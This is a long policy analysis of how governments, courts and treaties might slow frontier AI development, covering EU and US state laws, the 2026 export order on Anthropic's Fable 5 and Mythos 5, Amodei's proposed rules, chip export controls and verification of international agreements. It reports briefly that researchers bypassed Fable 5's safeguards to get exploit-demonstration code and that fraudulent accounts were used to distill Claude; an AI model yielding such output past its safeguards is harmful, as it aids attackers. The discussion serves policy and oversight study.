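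The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must test such a model, reduce its risks, guard it against theft and report serious incidents. Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. The Commission can now test a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the lab to improve its safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a lab that refuses, up to a maximum of $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in annual turnover.

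The Act excludes research and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission cannot stop a training run. Nor could it recall a new model that a lab kept in California for its own research. A lab that plans to sell the model in Europe must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will cross the threshold, and the lab may learn this before training ends. The notice gives officials some warning, and a lab that expected trouble in Europe might choose to delay the run.

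California's SB 53 applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state's emergency office about critical incidents within 15 days. They must also send that office regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal deployment. The law does not require an independent audit.

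SB 53 also requires a large developer to comply with the framework it has published. A lab that promised in its framework to pause and then didn't could be fined, which gives a voluntary stopping rule some legal force. But the lab can rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The fine is also small for a frontier lab. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), and a $1 million fine equals about 35 minutes of those payments.

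New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths from a biological weapon. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. California's legislature had earlier passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to have a safety plan and a means of complete shutdown before they began training. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

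Under the 2025 text of SB 813, California's attorney general would authorise private organisations to certify AI models, and a developer with a certificate would gain a defence if someone sued it over an injury or property damage. An organisation could revoke a certificate, which would remove the defence but would not stop the developer from training or selling models.

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, lists Illinois's SB 315 with SB 53 and RAISE as transparency legislation that Anthropic supported. He wrote in June 2026 that such laws had been right while nobody knew what form the dangers would take, but that governments now needed the power to block or reverse a release. His call for that power suggests that the three state laws don't provide it.

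### What orders have done

Governments have used laws written for other purposes to stop people from using AI models. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It cited a data leak, a lack of age checks and no legal basis for collecting so much personal data for training. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for users to keep their conversations out of training.

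The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered, while more Italians began using tools to get around it. OpenAI kept training its models and selling them elsewhere during the block. The order changed how the company handled its users' data, as the authority wanted, but it is not evidence that a national regulator can slow development abroad.

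The US government acted much faster against Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Anthropic also gave a few trusted organisations Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June it received a letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* traces the letter's legal basis to a 2018 law that allows interim export controls on emerging technologies. This was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

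The government's order covered only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer because it could not reliably check nationality in real time.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions another possible motive. A single-source report said officials feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic said officials had never raised this. The letter was still unpublished when Hoefer wrote, so readers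 had to rely on accounts from people with a stake in the story.

Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. It had also promised officials earlier access to future models, along with staff and computing power for testing them.

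There is little sign that the order slowed capability progress. It restricted who could use two finished models but did not cover Anthropic's other models, and the company still finished another model in July. Foreign staff could not use the company's best models for those 18 days, which may have slowed some research. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports critics' argument that the shutdown gave Chinese developers time to catch up.

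The order also affected OpenAI, a rival that had not received one. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Altman said OpenAI would first offer its new GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners the administration approved, because the government had asked it to. OpenAI complied but warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default". A lab that has just seen a competitor lose its best product may treat a government request almost as an order.

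In August 2026, Texas paused grid approvals for data centres, which acted on computing power rather than on models. Data centres that already have power keep running during such a pause, so it cannot interrupt a training run in progress. It can delay a later run if the lab was counting on a site that is still waiting for its connection and the lab has no spare capacity elsewhere. The effect on models would appear long after the pause, and a lab could avoid some of it by building in another state. The pause would also delay careful and careless labs alike.

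### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's proposals would give officials the powers that these laws and orders do not, but only over companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Diario TI describe the proposals in the most detail.

| Principle | What a lab would have to do | Who would enforce it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess the dangers when it starts training or internally using a new frontier model, as well as at release; report serious incidents | Independent auditors would check the assessments |
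| Testing and audits | Submit models to tests on biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security | Government agencies or licensed firms would test; officials could block a release, a training run or internal use |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outside examiners access like an employee's | Evaluators would check safety practices from inside, as some bank supervisors do |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors | A qualified agency could extend the wait |
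| Pacing | Meet safety standards that rise with the model's capability | An agency would set the thresholds; officials could block training or deployment |

In June, Amodei had proposed letting the government block a model's deployment if outside tests found an unacceptable risk, and he compared this to how aviation regulators treat aircraft. By November he also wanted officials to be able to stop training and internal use. That would close the gap in the European law, because a lab could no longer avoid the regulator by not releasing its model.

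The first three principles would mostly give officials information. Thezvi supports all of them but asks who decides whether a risk assessment or a test result is good enough. He notes that the major labs already test their models and let outsiders test them, so a duty to test changes little unless a bad result has consequences. Amodei's second principle would give a bad result consequences by letting officials act on an unacceptable risk, though the law would still have to define what counts as one.

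The fourth principle is the most specific. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes Amodei as writing that the wait "would function as a control rod", which in a nuclear reactor absorbs neutrons to keep the chain reaction from running away. Safety and security work could continue during the wait, as it can under Anthropic's own 14-day rule.

If each new model doubles the pace of research, Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay progress by only 7 days, while the legal wait would delay it by 30 to 45 days per generation, or six to nine months over six generations. A law would bind every American lab, so one lab's lead over another would no longer limit the delay. The American lead over Chinese labs would still limit it, and Amodei puts that lead at six to 12 months at most.

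To enforce the wait, an official would need to know when training ended, which model the researchers were using and what they were using it for. Embedded evaluators could get the first two from access logs. The purpose is harder to determine because safety work and capability research overlap.

A lab could also avoid the wait by taking smaller steps. Suppose the law defined "much more capable" as a gain of five points on Epoch AI's index. A lab that used each new model as soon as it had gained four points would never have to wait, though it might gain 20 points in a year and a half. Legislators could close this loophole by counting all progress since the last wait, but they would need a measure of capability that labs could not easily manipulate.

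The fifth principle would have the largest effect on pace. Amodei prefers it to a cap on computing power and, as WPXI quotes him, would block "the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety improves to match. This targets the danger more directly than a cap, since a lab can make a model more capable without more chips. But unlike the number of chips, a model's capability can't be measured before training starts, so officials would have to rely on forecasts or stop a run partway through.

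Amodei proposes no values for the thresholds, so nobody can say which 2026 models the rule would have stopped. GPT-6.2 Astra would have been an obvious candidate, because OpenAI rated it Critical for cybersecurity and High for self-improvement. OpenAI decided that its safeguards were good enough to release the model. Under the fifth principle, an agency would have made that decision, though it might also have approved the release.

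AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing similarly, as moderating when AIs above a given capability appear within a jurisdiction. The group's earlier plan put international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but the group now thinks it may be good to start with domestic regulation. Common Dreams reports that other safety experts think Amodei's rules would not stop the most dangerous advances. Whether they are right depends largely on the missing thresholds. A high threshold would let almost everything through, while a low one could come close to the full stop that Amodei opposes.

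### Regulatory capture

David Sacks's claim that Amodei's plan amounts to regulatory capture is weaker against the November version, which exempts smaller companies. A startup would face no new duties if it built products on someone else's model, but it would if it trained a frontier model. It would then already be spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training, so a few million more on tests and lawyers would probably not determine whether it survived.

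Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, thinks the exemption makes matters worse. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, reports his argument that rules for a few rich labs let those labs write the rules and keep everyone else out. The risk is real because an agency would need experts to set capability thresholds, and most of those experts work at the labs or used to. A lab could also argue for a threshold just above its own next model.

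Anthropic's lobbying gives critics another reason for suspicion. Diario TI, drawing on TechCrunch, reports that a draft bill by the company, which became known in October, sought to override state laws, but that Amodei argued in an essay a few weeks later that states should be free to go further. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, said that Anthropic lobbies for minimal oversight regardless of what its chief executive writes. If he is right, legislators should judge the company by the bills it proposes.

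Regulatory capture would be bad, but not obviously worse than having no rules for the labs. Without rules, the companies would go on setting their own thresholds and judging their own compliance. Capture would leave roughly the same arrangement in place, with official approval added. It would be worse than having no rules if the captured rules also shut out competitors or replaced stricter state laws. Legislators could reduce the danger by publishing the thresholds and the reasons for them, and by stopping officials from moving straight to a lab they had regulated.

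### Arbitrary officials and slow ones

Le Pogam also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it. This is not quite fair, since Amodei's June proposal limited the power to block a release to four named dangers and asked for protection against political favouritism, and his November essay asks for clear procedures. But the Fable 5 case shows what can happen without such procedures.

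Hoefer's main objection to that order is that no published standard connected a test result to a penalty. He says officials might have applied an incremental-risk standard, which would restrict a model only if it let an attacker do something that other available tools did not, or a capability standard, which would restrict a model for having a dangerous ability even if other models had the same one. By Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 would have passed the first standard and failed the second.

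The choice between these standards matters greatly for the pace of AI. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that the government's apparent standard "would essentially halt all new model deployments", because someone will eventually get round any model's safeguards. Some people would welcome such a halt, but it would affect only releases, and labs could go on training more dangerous models in private. Hoefer still sees a serious case for the capability standard, because nobody can take back an ability that has already spread. He also warns that agencies may drift towards it simply because it is easier to apply, since the other standard requires up-to-date knowledge of every rival model in the world.

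Favouritism is harder to rule out when an order is secret. In March 2026, three months before the Fable order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government generally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Contract talks had broken down after Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The company sued in two courts. A federal judge in California paused the designation, but an appeals court in Washington refused to, according to News Anyway.

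Nothing in the public record connects this quarrel with the export order. But in June the Commerce Department issued a binding order to a company already in conflict with the administration, while OpenAI received a request. The cases differed in that Fable 5 was already on the market, which may have justified the different treatment, but a published standard would have let outsiders judge whether it did.

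In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic limited how customers could use its model, and the government responded with a penalty that could have cost it many other contracts. Those limits did not cover the pace of development, but executives thinking of delaying a model the military wanted would probably remember the case.

Another problem is that legislation is slow. Officials can act very quickly under an existing national security power, as they did with the Fable order three days after the release. But New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, does not take effect until January 2027. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows more than twentyfold in that time. Amodei proposes writing the powers into law before they are needed and letting an agency set and revise the thresholds. That would make the response faster, but it would also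 give the same officials more discretion, which makes arbitrary decisions more likely unless courts can review them quickly.

### Federal law and the states

State laws would matter less if Congress overrode them, which lawyers call preemption. In 2025 Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's tax bill. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports that Amodei criticized the ban in those words in the New York Times and warned that it would leave the country with neither state nor federal rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

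Supporters of preemption reasonably argue that because a lab releases one model to the whole country, 50 sets of state tests would cost a great deal without a proportionate gain in safety. States also differ in expertise, and few could judge whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon.

Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Thezvi agrees on frontier safety but would accept federal preemption on more ordinary subjects, such as deepfakes and content labels. Their position is stronger while federal rules are weak or missing. If Congress enacted all five principles and funded a capable agency, states would have less to add, and conflicting thresholds could become a nuisance.

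A US state might struggle to stop a training run, because a lab can use data centres elsewhere. The state could perhaps regulate sales instead. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in very small enclosures, including pigs raised in other states. A state might forbid the sale of models trained without certain safeguards. That would give labs a reason to use those safeguards wherever they trained, though a lab could still train a model without them for its own use.

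### Could lawsuits do the job?

Some opponents of new rules think liability is enough because a company that has to pay for the harm it causes will take care to avoid it. Liability also doesn't require officials to predict the danger or choose a threshold, and a court can look at what a lab knew and did. Even if the industry captures a regulator, an injured person can still sue.

Liability works poorly for the largest harms because a lab can lose no more than it is worth, and a severe enough disaster might leave no court to hear the case. Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion has a one in 100 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the lab's own expected loss is only $10 billion. A $20 billion precaution that removed the danger would be well worth it for society, but it would cost the lab twice what it expected to lose.

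Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability, and he would not let a company escape a lawsuit just because it had followed the regulations. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports the same position. The 2025 text of SB 813 would have done nearly the opposite by giving certified developers a defence against lawsuits. Such a defence gives labs a reason to accept certification voluntarily, but it also weakens the pressure on them to do more than the certifier asks.

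A lawsuit can also seek a court order, which could stop training. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to children and, in September, asked the judge to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. In October eight states sued the company. They sought penalties and a ban on developing self-improving models unless OpenAI could ensure that the models were aligned with human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

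The broadest case began on 12 November, when four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco under California's unfair competition law. They asked the court to halt the development or deployment of new models until safety measures catch up. If they won, the order would bind five rivals at once, which no statute in the table allows. Head Topics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* reports that the groups accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance and say they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with it. California's Supreme Court accepted diverted resources as grounds for suing in a 2023 case, so the groups may well get a hearing.

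An order to halt is much less likely. A judge would have to decide how much safety is enough, with no legal standard to apply and no staff able to test a model. The companies would also appeal and might ask a higher court to suspend the order in the meantime. *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*, in Tom's Guide, notes that the suit changed nothing for users when the groups filed it. Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November.

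Lawsuits can still influence a lab before any ruling. After Florida filed its motion, OpenAI's spokesman pointed out that the company had paused training its most capable models. Florida probably did not cause the pause, which followed a security incident. But the reply shows that a halt can be useful in court. A company that has been sued over a danger will also find it harder to claim later that it did not know about it.

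### Federal policy in December 2026

President Trump has resisted most of this. He argues that strict rules would slow American progress and let China catch up, and in September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. His administration has preferred voluntary arrangements, such as the White House accord. An executive order of 2 June expanded the government's role in AI security, and Amodei welcomed it as an incremental step.

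Administration officials oppose licensing in general, but they have already practised a form of it in a case where they saw a threat to national security. Ten days after that order, the Commerce Department took the strongest action any American agency had yet taken against an AI company. No statute requires a lab to get approval before releasing a model, but Anthropic effectively needed it for 18 days. When the action ended, Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

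This suggests that the obstacle to slowing AI is more political than technical. The government has shown it can make a lab withdraw a model within hours. It has not tried to stop a training run. To do that, it would need to know the run was under way and have legal grounds to intervene. A new law could provide both through the risk assessments and blocking powers that Amodei proposes.

Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections and have stressed the need to regulate AI. The new Congress convenes in January 2027, the same month the RAISE Act takes effect and Anthropic is due to start its postponed pretraining run. Head Topics describes Trump as open to more guardrails, but overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. Supporters of regulation would therefore need either many Republican votes or a bill mild enough for Trump to sign.

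## Rivalry between states and international agreements

A federal pacing law would bind every frontier lab in the United States but none in China. Unless Chinese labs slowed down too, the American lead over them would limit how long the law could delay a capability.

### Would a slowdown hand the lead to China?

Opponents of a US slowdown argue that the country that builds powerful AI first will gain a large military and economic advantage, and that China won't wait. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks as saying the US is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". Amodei shares much of this view. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him as accepting that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them.

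Even on these assumptions, the US has some room to slow down. If American labs worked at half speed while Chinese labs continued at full speed, the US would lose half a month of lead every month, so a six-month lead would last a year. The same lead would allow for four to six of Amodei's proposed legal waits if each used up 30 to 45 days of it.

Chinese labs might also slow down without meaning to if American labs did, because they learn so much from them. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Chinese labs train on the outputs of American models (distillation), copy methods that others have already proved, and buy training data months later at a much lower price. The article cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that US labs have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. That advantage alone should give US labs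 a lead of about 13 months, but distillation shortens it by about six and a half.

By those figures, if American labs stopped completely, Chinese labs would catch up in about seven months, assuming copying kept helping them as much as it does now. If copying stopped helping, they would take up to 13 months. That becomes more likely as they approach the frontier and have less to copy.

The effect also depends on how the US slows down. If American labs held finished models back for an extra six months, Chinese labs would lose six months of new models to learn from, so the real gap might not shrink. A limit on computing power would reduce the US lead more, but perhaps less than people expect. A 16-fold advantage in computing power is four doublings, and if these are worth 13 months, each is worth a little over three. US labs could then give up half of their computing power and keep just over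 half of a seven-month lead. If they gave up three-quarters, they would keep about two weeks.

ChinaTalk concludes that the US could probably regulate its labs without an agreement with China and stay ahead. But the evidence on distillation is thin, and the calculation assumes that the past relationship between computing power and capability will hold. If AI dramatically speeds up its own development, a lead of a few months could become a much larger lead in capability, and both countries would be more reluctant to give it up.

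Qian thinks that many American fears about China have little to do with the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, but it can't use that power to train frontier models without enough advanced chips. Its researchers abroad also aren't returning in large numbers. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with pacing, nobody had a clear answer. If no lead is ever large enough, competition with China will always be an argument against slowing down.

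### How far behind are Chinese models?

Published estimates of the gap range from about four months to more than a year, partly because they compare different models. Epoch AI compares the best public models from each country. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested two Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on hacking tasks. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested one of those models on a broader set of benchmarks.

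| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, November 2026 | US and Chinese models, in his own judgement | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | The best public US and Chinese models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | The best open-weight and closed models from any country | 4 months on average |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Chinese open-weight models and closed US models on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
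| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier on many benchmarks | About 8 months |

Epoch AI's four-month figure is a guide to how soon anyone will be able to download a given capability. It does not compare countries, because American companies also publish open-weight models and Chinese companies keep some of their best models closed.

The size of the gap also depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI equates the four-month gap for open models with about 8 points on its index, but at 14.5 points a year, the frontier would take almost seven months to gain that much. Both figures can be right, because an open model may match a closed one from four months earlier just after newer closed models have jumped ahead. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to compare smooth trend lines, because labs release models only every few weeks or months and two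 models rarely have exactly the same score.

How far DeepSeek V4 Pro appears to lag depends on the test. On AISI's narrow tasks, which test particular hacking skills, it did about as well as a model released five months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it did worse than a model released seven months earlier. CAISI's broader tests put it eight months behind.

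AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, so Chinese models seemed to be catching up. But AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps in hacking ability it saw in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The Decoder reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was still far behind the leading US models in a later joint test by AISI and CAISI.

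Caixin Global (2026) reports near parity, citing a 2.7% difference in performance from Stanford's AI Index. But a gap in scores can be small on an easy test even when one country is many months behind. All the comparisons based on dates use release dates, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead to allow for unreleased models. A government deciding how far to slow down would most need to compare the models that labs use internally to build the next ones, and no public measurement does that for both countries.

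### US controls on chips for China

The clearest attempt by any government to slow AI development targets another country's labs. Since October 2022, companies have needed a US licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips, and officials have usually refused to grant one. The controls also cover the machines that make advanced chips and many chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

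The first version of the US chip export rule covered only chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly. Nvidia designed versions with slower connections for China, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. The US closed this gap a year after the first version. President Trump has since been willing to sell China some chips that are more powerful, such as Nvidia's H200, but Beijing has avoided them to help its own chipmakers, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

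Chinese executives have given some of the best evidence that the controls hurt. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, saying in 2024 that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", not money. In May 2025 a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business called the shortage of chips the company's most severe problem. Copying rivals' methods doesn't fully make up for the shortage. As Epoch AI points out, even a lab that instantly understood a rival's new method might need three months to train a model with it, and the rival would advance further in that time.

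The controls only partly explain the 16-fold gap in computing power. The think tank Brookings also cites Chinese labs' limited capital, and 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepSeek may have had enough money, but some of its competitors would probably have bought far fewer chips than American labs even without the controls.

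Chinese companies have found ways around US export controls on chips. They rent American chips in data centres in Southeast Asia, and smugglers bring others into China. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, though they thought the number could be as low as 10,000 or as high as several hundred thousand.

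Distillation lets Chinese labs benefit from American chips without having any. *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, by Wildeford and Bearman, reports that Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and blamed three Chinese companies. ChinaTalk reports a later campaign by Alibaba with 151 million exchanges. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) counters that American labs are calling a widely accepted technique theft. Labs commonly distill their own models, but that doesn't answer the complaint about fraudulent accounts.

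American labs are trying to stop others from distilling their models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data distillers can collect by 90 to 99%, but it expects distillers to adapt. A lab can hide a model's reasoning from customers, but it can't easily hide the code the model writes for them. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says that distillation helps a great deal with some abilities and much less with others.

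The controls have probably slowed Chinese labs, but nobody can observe how those labs would have done without them, and Chinese models have stayed within months of the frontier. One government can therefore hold back another country's labs without their consent, though apparently not by much. The controls also risk retaliation, since China can restrict the rare earths that American industry needs.

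### What inspectors would have to check

An agreement would need something that inspectors can count. Chips are the best candidate because frontier training needs so many of them. Suppose an Nvidia H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. A training run of 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in California's law, would then need about 29,000 chips for 100 days. A data centre that size uses tens of megawatts and is hard to hide from satellites. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. A register of new chips could start with its factories, though it would also have to cover China's own, and chips already in use would be harder to find.

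Inspectors would also have to learn what the chips were doing without learning the lab's secrets. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023).

1. Each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the weights it is working on.
2. The lab gives inspectors a record of its training.
3. Inspectors check that the fingerprints match the record, and rerun small parts of the training to confirm that the record is genuine.

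Inspectors wouldn't need to check every chip. If a lab used 1% of its chips for a secret run, a random sample of 300 would miss all of those chips only about 5% of the time. But the sample would have to come from a complete list of the lab's chips, and any in a hidden data centre would be missing from the list.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as protected whistleblowers. If one method failed, another might still catch cheating. Satellites, interviews and shipping records are available now, but much of the monitoring equipment either does not exist yet or has not been tested against a government determined to cheat.

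Changes in how labs train models make a treaty harder to verify. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining's share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing would fall from 67% in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026, while later training would rise from 5% to 55%. A treaty that counted only pretraining would then miss most training. Reinforcement learning is also harder to recognise, because a model practising tasks spends much of its time producing answers, as it does when it serves customers.

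Finally, the parties to an AI treaty would need to catch cheating within weeks and respond quickly. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. The convention had no inspectors, and the programme ran for about two decades.

### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence an extinction risk, has written one of the most complete proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would create a coalition led by the US and China, with these main rules:

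- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, or use more than 10²³ to train an existing model further. Inspectors monitor training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.
- Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips must be in a facility that inspectors monitor.
- Nobody may do research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.
- Members respond to violations with measures such as sanctions. As a last resort, they may sabotage or destroy the chips, including those of countries that never joined.

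This is much stricter than pacing. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations, 21 times the limit, and that even DeepSeek-V3 took more than three times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but labs could not train new ones on that scale.

The limit on unmonitored clusters is so low because a small cluster can do as much computation as a large one if it runs for longer. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would need about five years to reach the limit for training a new model. They would reach the lower limit for further training in six months, so small hidden clusters would still be a danger.

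Better methods would also weaken the limits over time. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, after three years 10²⁴ calculations would achieve what took 2.3 × 10²⁵ at the start. This is why MIRI wants to restrict research as well. But inspectors can't count ideas, and a ban on research could require governments to watch scientists closely and forbid much harmless work.

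The MIRI team believes its plan would have been technically sufficient at the time, but concedes that the political will to adopt it does not exist. Anyone who thinks careful labs can build superintelligence safely will object that the treaty gives up large benefits. The most serious objection is that using force to uphold the treaty could start the kind of catastrophe it is meant to prevent, for example if one nuclear power misread the evidence and bombed another's data centres. Without a credible penalty, however, a country could break the agreement and keep whatever lead it gained.

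### What governments have agreed so far

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. The White House said the two sides would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump calls the technology "super intelligence" and claimed that Xi liked the term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but did not explicitly confirm Trump's claim.

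In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that this work had begun. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. In the reported remarks, he did not describe a completed round of talks or mention any limit on training.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the channel could work, each government would have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents justify a call. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into systems in either country might be one. The channel could help contain a runaway agent, but it would not slow the development of new agents.

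On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement that humans must keep control of AI. He wants the G20, a group of large economies that includes the US and China, to sign a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims: people should be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong, developers should be open about risks, independent experts should check their work, and AI should serve the public good. Burnham cited AISI's warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, though AISI was "highly uncertain" about this.

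None of the four aims directly limits the pace of development. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) urged Britain to lead negotiations on a ban, but Burnham did not propose one. The leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and Burnham admitted that the world needed to move faster than that, according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. AISI plans to publish details of new standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami, so some technical work could start earlier.

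Burnham would need Trump's support. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts his appeal with Trump's claim in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. It also reports that America's testing centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, which is very little for a country that might have to inspect a rival's data centres.

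### Is an agreement possible?

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may already have achieved nearly as much as the US-China relationship allows. He argues that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. Chinese leaders could therefore see a proposal to slow down together as a way of keeping them in second place. American policy gives them some reason to think so. In his November essay, Amodei says he wants the US to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". The two aims are compatible, and the US could even bargain with a promise to relax the controls, but China would have little reason to accept a slowdown that left it permanently behind.

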